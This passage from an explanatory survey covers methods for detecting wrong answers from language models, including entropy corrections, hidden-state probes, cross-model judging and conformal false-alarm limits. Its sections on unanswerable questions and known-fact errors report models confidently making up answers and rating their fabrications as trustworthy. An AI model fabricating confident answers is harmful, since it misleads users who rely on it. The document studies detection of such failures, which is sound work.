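| Estimated missing mass | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Corrected number of meanings | 3.3 | 17.5 |
| Semantic entropy from counts | 0.80 | 1.75 |
| Corrected entropy | 1.00 | 2.66 |

The last row uses a formula that Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen developed for estimating the diversity of species. It first shrinks each observed share p̂ to p = (1 − n₁/N)p̂, which leaves room for unseen meanings. It then divides each term of the entropy by the chance that a meaning with that share would appear in the sample at all:

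$$\hat H = -\sum_{\text{seen meanings}} \frac{p \ln p}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

In the second case, the formula cuts the share of each answer that appeared only once from 0.10 to 0.04. A meaning that rare has about a one in three chance of appearing in ten answers, so the formula counts each one roughly three times to account for similarly rare meanings that didn't appear.

The correction can change which of two questions looks riskier. Ten answers in groups of 3, 3, 2 and 2 have an ordinary entropy of 1.37, while ten answers in one group of six and four single answers have an entropy of 1.23. After correction, the first sample's entropy is 1.46 and the second's is 1.84, because the second sample suggests that many more answers have yet to appear. AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks answers, so a correction can improve it only through reversals like this.

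### Better estimates, small gains in detection

The Good–Turing count fails if all ten answers differ, because N − n₁ is then zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a count from a graph, in which each answer is a point and the lines between points are weighted by how similar the answers are. A matrix derived from the graph, the Laplacian, has one eigenvalue of zero for each separate piece of the graph, so the number of eigenvalues near zero is a rough count of meanings. In the version Pawar and colleagues tested, the hybrid takes the larger of the two counts and uses the graph alone if every answer is different.

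McCabe and colleagues report that their hybrid and one other count of meanings flag wrong answers at least as well as many of the best alternatives. But on GPT-5.4 the hybrid hardly changed the results. Its AUROC was within about 0.01 of ordinary semantic entropy's on six of Pawar and colleagues' seven datasets, and on the seventh, which had only 30 questions, AUROC fell from 0.620 to 0.595. When all the sampled answers have the same meaning, no meaning appears only once, so the estimated missing mass is 0 and the score stays at 0. Correcting for unseen answers therefore can't help detect errors that the model always repeats.

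SHADE, a method from Pan and colleagues, blends the two counts more gradually. It uses a weighted average of the counts when the estimated missing mass is low and a smoothed version of the larger count when the mass is high. Pan and colleagues tested it on OPT-6.7B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, and used 100 answers per question to set the reference number of meanings. The AUROCs are averages over four question datasets.

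| Answers drawn | Average error in the number of meanings: simple count | SHADE | AUROC: ordinary entropy | SHADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.18 | 2.86 | 0.671 | 0.694 |
| 8 | 3.83 | 2.83 | 0.703 | 0.709 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 3.01 | 0.705 | 0.694 |

SHADE estimated the number of meanings better at every sample size, but its advantage in detecting wrong answers was small with five sampled answers and had disappeared by ten. The advantage at five also depends on the baseline. Pan and colleagues report a separate AUROC of 0.639 for "discrete semantic entropy", although they define it the same way as ordinary entropy.

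McCabe and Huang found the same pattern with SENECA, which computes a self-consistent estimate of the missing mass. It starts with a guess, shrinks the observed shares to make room for that much unseen probability, and spreads the unseen probability over an estimated number of unseen meanings. It then calculates how much probability a new sample of the same size would be expected to miss, and adjusts the guess until the two agree.

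McCabe and Huang compared SENECA with seven other estimators on 72 artificial distributions, drawing 1,000 simulated samples of ten from each. When there were more possible labels than draws, SENECA had the lowest average error for all eight families of distribution. For evenly spread labels, its error was 0.49 nats, compared with 0.73 for Chao and Shen's formula and 1.39 for the uncorrected formula. SENECA also did best at estimating the diversity of tropical insects from small samples of 58 collections.

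The same researchers then tested how well it detected wrong answers from five open models of 3.8 to 32 billion parameters, using six datasets with up to 1,000 questions each. SENECA and four other entropy estimators all beat ordinary semantic entropy, but their AUROCs differed by no more than about 0.00055. SENECA-U, a variant that takes its number of meanings from the graph, came third, behind the graph count alone and McCabe and colleagues' hybrid. A detector only has to rank questions, and a plain count of meanings did this as well as a careful estimate of entropy.

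Dropping the groups altogether made more difference in some of Pawar and colleagues' tests. Von Neumann entropy instead uses the similarities between answers directly, so ten nearly identical answers can still score slightly above 0. With GPT-5.4, it raised the AUROC from 0.49 to 0.75 on the financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on cheques. But with the older GPT-4.1-mini, its AUROC on the same summaries was 0.47, which is worse than guessing.

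### The quantum tensor network method

Vipulanandan and colleagues, at the University of Miami, try to correct the probabilities of the answers a model did give. Their method has no Good–Turing term. It treats each answer's probability as uncertain and estimates how much a small disturbance would change it:

1. Draw ten answers and record the probability of each.
2. Turn these probabilities into a smooth curve and treat the curve as the wave function of a quantum system. Construct a tensor network, a mathematical model of interacting particles, that has this wave function as one of its characteristic states.
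3. Disturb the model slightly and calculate how much its states change. A large change marks a probability as unreliable.
4. Move unreliable probabilities toward 0.5, where the entropy is highest, and leave reliable ones almost alone.
5. Group the answers by entailment, add up the adjusted probabilities, and compute the Rényi entropy, −ln Σp², where p is each group's share.

The method borrows its mathematics from quantum mechanics but runs on an ordinary workstation. Setup takes 45 to 60 seconds, and the method then adds 6 to 10 milliseconds per question.

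The paper reports 116 experiments on trivia, reading, search and arithmetic questions, using eight open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The models answered in full sentences in 52 experiments and gave short answers in the other 64, of which 24 used models trained to follow instructions and 40 used models without that training. Many experiments repeat the same model and questions at a different numerical precision (16, 8 or 4 bits), so they amount to far fewer than 116 independent tests.

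Vipulanandan and colleagues compared the method with entropy over wordings, both versions of semantic entropy, asking the model whether its answer is true, and a classifier trained on hidden states. They report that it won more often than any of these by AUROC and held up better at low precision. But they give only win rates and charts, not an average improvement in AUROC, and describe the results as equal to or higher than those of existing methods. Without the adjustment, Rényi entropy did slightly worse than ordinary semantic entropy, so any advantage comes from steps 2 to 4.

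Their example doesn't show the benefit they describe. They write that the adjustment raises Saudi Arabia's probability and lowers the entropy, but in their table Saudi Arabia's share falls from 89% to 86%, and the Rényi entropy, calculated from the same table, rises from 0.23 to 0.30 nats. The final figure is lower than semantic entropy mainly because this kind of Rényi entropy can never exceed ordinary entropy for the same shares.

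The method also needs token probabilities, so customers can't use it with most leading commercial models. Nobody has shown that the gains carry over to models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

### The cost of repeated sampling

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, although a system can generate them in parallel to save time. Grouping the answers takes further computation. If the program compares each new answer, in both directions, with one member of every existing group, ten answers take 18 comparisons when they all agree and 90 when they all differ. McCabe and Huang spent about three days grouping answers on a single processor, or roughly nine seconds per question for each model.

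More answers don't reliably improve detection. Pawar and colleagues tried 3 to 20 answers and got the highest average AUROC on text with 10, but the best number varied by dataset.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) uses the missing mass to decide when to stop sampling answers. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected missing mass is 0.46 after one answer, 0.13 after five, 0.06 after ten and 0.01 after twenty. Each new answer reduces it by less than the one before, so the rule stops once the estimated reduction falls below a cutoff chosen to fit the total budget. If the model is asked for an obscure birthday and guesses evenly among 365 dates, each answer reduces the missing mass by less than 0.3 percentage points. The rule would soon stop sampling, leaving more of the budget for questions where more answers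 are likely to help.

Noorani and colleagues derive the rule by assuming that the model's answers follow the true distribution. If a model gives the same wrong date ten times, the estimated missing mass is 0, even though the right answer hasn't appeared. They therefore calibrate the practical version on questions with known answers.

### Missing mass in the training data

Kalai and colleagues also use the Good–Turing estimate to bound how often a model gets birthdays wrong, but they apply it to the training data instead of to answers. If some share of the birthday statements in the training data are each the only one about that person, about the same share of future birthday questions will concern people whose birthday never appeared in training. The model can only guess at these or decline to answer.

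Their theorem says that, with at least 99% probability, a model's error rate on such facts satisfies

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where N is now the number of training statements, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training data. With 100 million statements, s at 20% and δ at 0, the error rate is at least 18%. With only one million, the third term is much larger and the minimum drops to about 8%. The bound is close to the best possible for large datasets. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a suitable training method can keep the error rate below about 20.1% in the larger example.

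A model trained only to predict text tends to have a small δ, because if δ were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities could improve its predictions. Later training can increase δ, and a model that learns to decline more often can then have an error rate below 18%.

This result limits the error rate over all birthday questions, but it doesn't identify which answers are wrong. A model may have memorized one person's birthday that appeared once in the training data, and give it correctly in all ten attempts. For another person, it may give seven different dates in ten attempts, six of them only once. The training data's singleton rate is 20% in both cases, but the missing mass of the answers is 0 for the first person and 0.6 for the second, so only the missing mass can help a detector decide which of the two to flag.

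## Estimating the gap from inside the model, and the errors it misses

Anyone with access to a model's hidden states can estimate the knowledge gap before the model answers. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple formula that turns a hidden state into a score. It takes much less compute than drawing ten answers, because the model only has to process the question once. But it needs labelled questions to train on, and it can't be used on commercial models whose hidden states are private.

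### How a linear probe works

At each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

where h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training consists of choosing w and b so that the score is close to 1 when the model doesn't know the answer and close to 0 when it does. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, trained such probes on three open models in four steps.

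1. Ask each question eight times and mark the answers against a key. A fact is "known" if at least six answers are right, "weak" if two to five are, and "unknown" if at most one is.
2. Pick 5,000 facts, half known and half unknown, keeping only those unknown facts where all eight answers were wrong.
3. Run each question through the model once and save the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before an answer would begin.
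4. Fit a probe for each layer on four fifths of the facts, test it on the remaining fifth, and rotate until every fact has been in the test set.

The fitting step is ridge regression, which minimizes

$$\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where y is 1 for an unknown fact and 0 for a known one. The last term penalizes large weights. Without it, a formula with thousands of weights could fit the quirks of a few thousand examples.

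At the best layer, the probes' AUROC was 0.95 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.89 for Gemma-4-31B. Question length alone gave at most 0.58 and topic popularity at most 0.60, so neither alone explains the probes' performance.

These figures overstate performance because the test compares only the two extremes and omits weak facts, which a model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. A probe that reads only the question also gives every answer to that question the same score, right or wrong, as semantic entropy does.

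### Most of the facts were unknown anyway

Aijaz and colleagues built their test from 791,060 facts about Arab culture in Arabic Wikipedia, and asked language models about each one in Arabic and English. Between 67% and 93% of the facts counted as unknown, depending on the model and the language. These rates are somewhat too high because the automatic marking rejected some right answers.

In the same study, one sampled answer was enough to flag unknown facts with a precision of 0.91 to 0.97, meaning that 91% to 97% of the flags were correct. This is an efficient way to label a large set of questions whose answers are already available. It doesn't work on new questions that have no answer key, because someone has to mark the sampled answer first.

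The precision is also less impressive given that calling every fact unknown would be correct 71% to 88% of the time. An increase from 71% to 91% multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by about four. If only 10% of the facts were unknown, the same fourfold increase in odds would make fewer than a third of the flags correct.

The study's most striking result also depends on the answer key. In a simulation with Gemma-4-12B and Arabic questions, a check let a question through only if one sampled answer was correct according to the key. This cut confident wrong answers from 90.3% of questions to 1.6%, while accuracy fell only from 8.5% to 6.9%. A real system wouldn't have the key, so it would have to use a probe or some other score, and would do worse.

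### Using one model to check another

*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng et al., 2024) proposed using several language models to check one another's answers and decide when a model should decline to answer. The hope is that a second model has some of the knowledge the first lacks.

Obscure facts that one model doesn't know are mostly unknown to models from other families too. Aijaz and colleagues compared lists of the facts each model knew and didn't know. They measured the overlap between two models by dividing the number of facts on both models' lists by the number on at least one. The overlap between models from different families was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts, but only 0.16 to 0.61 for known facts.

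Chance alone would produce much of the first figure. If two models each lacked a random 85% of the facts, their lists of unknown facts would still overlap by 0.74. Relative to chance, the models overlapped more in the facts they knew (5 to 12 times the expected overlap) than in the facts they didn't (1.1 to 1.6 times). In practice the absolute figures matter more, because a second model can't supply a fact that neither model has.

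A second model can still expose a guess. Two models that pick a birthday at random will almost never pick the same date, so their disagreement shows that at least one is wrong. But the second model will also disagree with some of the first model's correct answers. Suppose two models have learned equally many facts, and their overlap is the number of facts they share divided by the number that either has learned. At an overlap of 0.16, the second model has learned only 28% of the facts the first has. At 0.61, it has learned 76%. If it guesses wrong on the rest, it raises a false alarm on between 24% and 72% of the first model's correct answers.

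Ordinary trivia is easier. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) compared three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that their known facts overlapped by about 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. By the same arithmetic, false alarms from a second model's ignorance would be about 10% on TriviaQA and 22% on Natural Questions.

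Agreement can also mislead if both models give the same default answer. Chauhan (2026) notes in *DECK* that a model asked for an obscure person's occupation sometimes settles on a common answer such as "politician" and repeats it confidently. A second model could easily settle on the same answer.

Chauhan also had models judge each other's answers directly. When GPT-4o judged Llama-3-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions, the AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.81 for the best score based on repeated answers. But for GPT-4o's own answers, the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached only 0.65, slightly below token probabilities (0.68). So a stronger judge doesn't always detect errors well. GPT-4o's remaining errors may be on questions that are hard for every model, or the answer key may be wrong for some of them.

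### How much hidden states add

A probe can score well by picking up information that is also available outside the model. To test for this, Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first built the best detector they could without hidden states. It used the prompt, the text and format of the answer, token probabilities, and agreement between repeated answers. They then added a hidden-state probe and measured the change in AUROC.

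| Task and model | Without hidden states | Hidden states alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming catalogue entries, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Naming catalogue entries, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |

The gains on the naming task are tiny, but that task is a poor test. The models had to give the catalogue number of a cybersecurity technique or weakness, and an answer counted as an error only if it contained a nonexistent number. The same invented numbers could appear in both the training and test data. For Qwen, a classifier given only the catalogue numbers reached 0.983, which left almost no room for improvement. On multiple choice, hidden states alone beat everything else combined, and adding them raised the AUROC by a modest but not negligible 0.03 to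 0.04.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) suggests why correctness is hard to predict. Using a model's hidden states to predict correctness improved on the best predictions from the prompt by at most 3 percentage points, which was within the noise, and did worse on obscure questions. Hidden states were much more useful for predicting whether a model would refuse to answer or make something up, beating a simple analysis of the prompt's words by 7.4 points. The paper's explanation is that the model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so its internal state must contain that information. Whether an answer is correct depends on the outside world, so the internal state need not reflect it.

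*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states from early in a model's reasoning add little to a baseline that already includes the question's difficulty. But they can still help distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which a probe that reads only the question cannot do.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) built a probe to detect wrong answers from Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a very small model. They paired each of 50 multiple-choice science questions with its right answer and with its wrong ones, and recorded the model's hidden states. The average difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers gives a direction. The probe flags a new answer as likely wrong if its hidden state falls short of a set threshold along that direction.

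Its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the probability of the answer. At a threshold of zero, it flags 56.9% of wrong answers and 29.7% of right ones. Armstrong and colleagues calculated these rates from bell curves fitted to the scores instead of counting flags. With these rates, a flag multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by only 1.9. Each test question had one right option and three wrong ones, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and 85% of the flags were correct. If 10% of answers were wrong, only 18% of the flags would be correct.

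### What a probe learns to recognize

A method's name can suggest that it detects truth when it detects something related to truth. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, trained probes to tell real names from invented ones in the Pythia models, whose training text is public. The real names typically appeared in that text a hundred times or more, and the invented ones at most twice. The probes' AUROC was above 0.9 for models with more than 2 billion parameters. Yet the same models preferred specific answers about the invented people and companies, even when a vaguer answer would have been correct.

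Hidden states show whether a name is familiar, but a model's training data may include a cyclist's name hundreds of times without including his birthplace. Familiarity is also of little help in detecting answers that repeat popular misconceptions, which are usually about familiar things.

Armstrong and colleagues trained probes on science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models, and the probes found largely different directions. This suggests that the models have no single general signal for truth, because such a signal should lead every probe to the same direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It was never above about 0.31, and in three of the models it was below 0.16 for every pair.

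On three small models, the science direction improved the choice of answers on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 percentage points, while a direction trained on TruthfulQA itself improved it by 38 to 45. Some of that difference may come from how TruthfulQA's true answers are worded. On a test of common-sense sentence completion, the science direction made choices worse by 11 to 27 points. It also did not help with free-form answers. When a model wrote five answers to each TriviaQA question, using the science direction to pick one gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for picking a correct answer whenever there was one.

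A probe's calibration set therefore has to resemble the questions it will meet, in format as well as subject.

### Wrong with certainty, despite knowing

A model can also get a question wrong even when it knows the answer. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues counted a fact as known if a model answered correctly in all six attempts. They then asked again with a differently worded introduction. When asked to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Across models and prompts, 3% to 14% of known facts got a wrong answer.

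Six correct answers don't prove that a model knows a fact regardless of how the question is worded, so the researchers looked for other evidence. They used steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's hidden states to push it toward true answers. Steering can only bring out knowledge the model already has. It corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known facts and 5% to 7% on unknown ones. This difference supports the distinction between known and unknown facts, although steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

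Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts came with high certainty, as measured by token probabilities or semantic entropy. On Natural Questions, Mistral-7B gave wrong answers for about 9% of the facts it knew, and about 40% of those answers had a high token probability. The model was confidently wrong on 3% to 4% of the questions it knew how to answer. No certainty threshold can catch these errors without also flagging many right answers.

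Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found a similar range, 10% to 40%, with stranger prompts, including one full of typos that told the model it only needed a passing grade. Training a model to follow instructions made its certainty less informative. About 20% of these errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-trained version. Gemma-2-27B was no better than the 9-billion-parameter version. Neither study tested the much larger models that companies now sell.

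Hidden states are more useful than certainty scores for detecting confident errors. In *HACK*, certainty scores detected errors well in general but did much worse on confident ones, while a probe that read the hidden state at the end of the prompt or answer did almost as well on confident errors as on errors in general. An average gain in AUROC can therefore understate what a probe adds, because the probe may catch errors that other methods miss.

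A second model may also help detect wrong answers. On facts that two models both knew, their errors overlapped by only 0.09 to 0.16, so when one model wrongly answers a question about a fact it knows, another model that knows the same fact will usually get it right.

### Failing to recall a word

*Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest examples of models failing to use knowledge they have. The study gave models a definition and asked for the word. When given a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, but it picked "unilateralism" from a list of four words. When told that the word begins with "u", it answered correctly in all 20 attempts.

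Repeated sampling would find no gap here. Xia and colleagues found that the models' stated confidence predicted these failures no better than chance, but signals computed from the model did predict them.

Each of the six models failed all 21 attempts on 15% to 29% of the English words. The models could still recognize about 11 of every 12 such words among four options. Some of that was inference from the definition, since models often chose a plausible wrong word when the right one was missing from the list. The effect of giving the first letter is better evidence of knowledge. The correct letter raised the success rate in English by 50 percentage points over trying again without it, and a wrong letter lowered the rate. Xia and colleagues can't rule out that the models were searching for any word that fitted both the letter and the definition.

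This weakens one of Aijaz and colleagues' arguments. They conclude that their unknown facts are truly missing from the models, partly because the right answer never appeared in eight attempts for more than 90% of them. Many obscure facts about Arab culture probably are missing, but repeated failure alone can't establish that, since "unilateralism" didn't appear in 21 attempts either.

### Questions that nobody can answer

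Chauhan sorts wrong answers by whether they stay the same when the model is asked again and by whether the model gives them a high probability. The table shows which methods should be able to catch each kind.

| | Answers vary | Answers stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | Repeated answers, or another model as judge | Only an independent judge |
| **Low probability** | Any of the three methods | Token probabilities, or another model as judge |

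Chauhan expected unanswerable questions to fall in the top right corner, which is the hardest, and tested 500 of them on three models. The right response is to say that the question has no known answer, but GPT-4o confidently made up an answer 91% of the time, Llama-3-8B 93% and Gemini-2.5-Flash 88%.

Chauhan then applied 15 scores based on repeated answers, token probabilities and judges. For GPT-4o, 13 of them had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate made-up answers as safer than correct responses. The worst was the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true, which had an AUROC of 0.68 on TriviaQA but 0.33 on these questions. This makes sense if the scores treat any expression of doubt as a warning sign, because the correct responses to these questions express doubt.

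But only about 47 of GPT-4o's responses were correct. With so few, a method that doesn't work would often score between 0.41 and 0.59 by chance. The 0.33 is clearly below that range, but a score of 0.48 is within it, so it shows that the method doesn't work without showing that it works backwards.

The results don't fully establish that the models repeated the same fabrication every time. For Llama-3-8B, 62% of responses were both consistent and probable, and another 27% were probable but varied. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the consistency measure gave the same value for every question, so the classification of their responses depends only on token probabilities.

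Probes on Llama's hidden states recovered a little of the missing signal. A last-layer probe trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.72 on that dataset but 0.44 on the unanswerable questions. Probes on two earlier layers reached 0.63 and 0.61 on the unanswerable questions, but only the 0.63 result was still distinguishable from chance after a correction for testing four layers. Chauhan recommends screening out unanswerable questions before using any of these scores.

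### Errors of reasoning

Suppose a patient has a rash on Sunday and takes a new drug for the first time on Monday. A model that attributes the rash to the drug gets the order of events wrong, even if its knowledge of the drug is complete. A probe that tests whether the model knows the relevant facts would miss this error.

Such errors can make up most of those that remain once models know a subject well. In a 2025 study of medical hallucinations by Yubin Kim and colleagues, physicians audited the remaining errors and traced 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or time rather than missing knowledge. That share comes from one medical evaluation, so it doesn't necessarily hold for trivia, where most questions need only a single fact.

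Repeated sampling can catch a reasoning error only if the model avoids it on some attempts.

More reasoning does little when a model lacks the relevant fact. When Aijaz and colleagues let Gemma-4-12B reason before answering, the share of Arabic questions counted as known rose only from 6.5% to 9.0%. The model also used about twice as many tokens on unknown facts as on known ones. Long reasoning might therefore be a crude sign that a fact is missing, though Qwen3.6-35B, one of the three models tested, reasoned for about as long on known facts as on unknown ones.

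### Which wrong answers a gap estimate can reveal

A gap estimate works best on the errors it was designed to detect, guesses about things the model never learned. Its usefulness for other errors depends on whether they leave a trace in the model's answers or hidden states.

| Kind of wrong answer | What a gap estimate can reveal |
|---|---|
| A new guess each time about an unknown fact | Usually detectable from repeated answers, and often from a probe on the question |
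| The same guess every time about an unknown fact | Invisible to repeated sampling, but a probe on the question may catch it |
| A slip on a fact the model knows | Detectable if the answers vary; a probe catches some of the confident cases |
| A misconception learned in training | Rarely detectable, because the model treats it much like knowledge |
| A made-up answer to an unanswerable question | Mostly missed, and some scores rank these answers as safer than honest doubt |
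| Faulty reasoning from known facts | Detectable only if the mistake changes between attempts or shows in the hidden states |

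## Limiting the share of right answers that are flagged

To limit its false alarms, a detector needs a calibration set made up entirely of right answers, but no information about wrong ones. The null hypothesis is that a new answer is right, and the detector flags the answer only if its score would be unusual for a right one, based on the calibration set. The method works with any score, including those computed from repeated answers, token probabilities or hidden states.

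### The conformal p-value

A conformal p-value ranks the new score among the calibration scores:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one}}{n+1}$$

where n is the number of right answers in the calibration set. Suppose there are 199, and three of them score at least as high as the new answer. Then p = (1 + 3)/200 = 0.02. A detector with a 10% limit on false alarms flags every answer whose p-value is 0.10 or less, so it flags this one.

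The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the new answer itself. If that answer is right, there are 200 scores from right answers. If these scores are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from first to 200th. Its p-value is 0.10 or less only if it ranks in the top 20, which has a 20/200, or 10%, chance of happening. Ties can only raise the p-value, which makes false alarms rarer.

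This argument holds for any model and any distribution of scores. For a limit α, the false alarm rate is at most α and, if there are no ties, at least α − 1/(n + 1). With 199 right answers and a 10% limit, it therefore lies between 9.5% and 10%. *GridAnchor* (2026) uses this result to check claims made by AI agents in charge of an energy system. It calibrates six types of claim separately, because their scores are distributed differently. If two equally common types shared a calibration set, their combined false alarm rate could meet a 10% limit even if the rate was 2% for one type and 18% for the other.

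The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of right answers the detector has for comparison. The detector therefore can't flag anything until it has nine right answers if the limit is 10%, or 99 if the limit is 1%.

A p-value of 0.02 doesn't mean that the answer has a 2% chance of being right. That chance also depends on how often the model is right overall and how often wrong answers score this high, and a calibration set of right answers contains no information about either. A high p-value doesn't show that an answer is right, either. If a model repeats a popular misconception ten times, the answer has the lowest possible semantic entropy and so a p-value of 1.

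### An unlucky calibration set

The 10% limit holds on average over all possible calibration sets. A company usually has only one, and Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that an average over other possible sets may not reassure it. With 199 right answers, nearly half of all calibration sets give a false alarm rate above 10%, and about one in twenty gives a rate near 14% or higher. With 999 right answers, about one in twenty gives a rate of 11.6% or higher.

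A stricter threshold can turn this into a guarantee about the set at hand. With 1,000 right answers, flagging only answers with p-values up to about 0.088 gives 90% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 10%. Bates and colleagues construct p-values that give such a guarantee at every threshold at once.

Sharing a calibration set also links the p-values of different answers, because an unlucky set makes them all too low. The link between any two is weak, but its effect grows when many p-values are combined. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, could test whether a batch of answers contains any wrong ones. Bates and colleagues show that if the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, and both are large, the test's chance of a false alarm is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

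Another standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, remains valid despite this dependence. It sorts the p-values of m answers and compares the smallest with q/m, the second smallest with 2q/m, and so on. It finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then flags that answer and all those before it. Bates and colleagues prove that, on average, at most a share q of the flags are false alarms, provided the new cases are independent of one another. This guarantee differs from a limit on the share of right answers that are flagged, and it can require far more data. With 100 answers and q at 10%, flagging just one answer requires a p-value of at most 0.001, and therefore at least 999 right answers for calibration. *GridAnchor* applies the procedure to all the claims in three messages together, and flags a message if any of its claims is flagged.

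### Combining several scores

No single score works best on every model and dataset, and a developer may not know in advance which to use. Adding several together is risky because changes in the scores can cancel out. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give an example with two independent scores that follow standard bell curves when a model's output is trustworthy. If a bad output raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1, the sum doesn't change. At a 10% false alarm rate, a detector that uses the sum catches only 10% of these outputs, while one that tests the scores separately catches 26%. When both scores rise by 1, the detector that uses the sum catches more, 55% compared with 47%.

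Li, Magesh and Veeravalli adapted the separate tests to language models. Their method has four steps.

1. Compute K different scores for the new question.
2. Turn each into a conformal p-value, using the same set of right answers.
3. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
4. Flag the answer if, for any j, the j-th smallest is no higher than the j-th threshold:

$$\text{threshold}_j = \frac{\alpha}{(1+\varepsilon)\left(1+\frac12+\cdots+\frac1K\right)}\times\frac{j}{K}$$

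The sum of fractions allows for scores that depend on one another in any way, and ε is a correction for the size of the calibration set. With five scores, a 10% limit and ε set to 0, a question might give these results:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted p-value | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Threshold | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.044 |
| Within the threshold? | No | No | Yes | No | No |

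The third p-value is within its threshold, so the detector flags the answer. Neither of the first two would have been enough without it.

A points system shows why the limit holds. A p-value gets 1 point if it is within the first threshold, 1/2 if it is between the first and second, 1/3 if it is between the second and third, and so on, with nothing above the fifth. A flag at the third threshold requires three p-values with at least 1/3 of a point each, and likewise at the other thresholds, so every flagged answer has at least 1 point. For a right answer, each p-value has about a 0.0088 chance of landing in each of the five bands, so the average total is 5 × 0.0088 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or 0.10 points. At most 10% of right answers can therefore have 1 point or more, so at most 10% are flagged.

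The argument does not require the scores to be independent, which matters because Li and colleagues compute all their scores from the same 20 answers. They use several versions of semantic entropy, a spectral score based on a graph of similarities between answers, and lexical similarity, which measures shared wording.

Allowing for any dependence between the scores makes the method cautious. If all five scores were identical, it would flag an answer only if their shared p-value was 0.044 or less, so the false alarm rate would be 4.4% instead of the permitted 10%. A simpler rule, which flags an answer if any of the five p-values is 0.02 or less, has the same 10% limit on false alarms and would also have flagged the example above. It works better than the sorted thresholds when one score is very unusual and the rest are ordinary, but worse when several are moderately unusual, such as three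 p-values of 0.025.

### The price of a guarantee for one calibration set

When ε is 0, the limit holds on average over calibration sets, as it does for a single score. A positive ε lowers all the thresholds so that the limit holds with probability 1 − δ for the calibration set actually used.

The calibration set must be large enough that, for every j, the true false alarm rate at the j-th threshold stays below 1 + ε times its average with probability at least 1 − δ/K². This rate varies between calibration sets according to a Beta(a, n + 1 − a) distribution, where a is the number of places in the ranking that fall within the threshold, or (n + 1) times the threshold, rounded down. The condition is hardest to meet at the first threshold, 0.0088, which depends on only about nine of 1,000 right answers.

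The table applies this condition to five scores, a 10% limit and 90% confidence.

| Right answers in the calibration set | Smallest ε that works | First threshold | Fifth threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | 0.004 | 0.022 |
| 6,200 | 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.029 |
| 93,000 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.040 |

Li and colleagues use 1,000 right answers by default. With that many, the correction is large, and the p-values of 0.020, 0.020 and 0.025 no longer trigger a flag. To be 90% sure that the false alarm rate stays under 10%, a developer has to set the detector for an average rate of at most 2.6%. A single score needed only a small adjustment, from 0.10 to 0.088, for the same data and confidence. A developer could avoid most of the larger correction by treating the combined result as one new score and calibrating it on a second set of right answers.

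Li and colleagues acknowledge that many datasets are too small to fully meet the theoretical requirement. They found that doubling the calibration set to 2,000 improved AUROC by no more than 0.002. This is expected because ε moves all the thresholds together and doesn't change how the method ranks questions.

### What the combined detector catches

Li and colleagues drew 20 answers to each question and measured the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 10%. The best single score for each model and dataset is in brackets.

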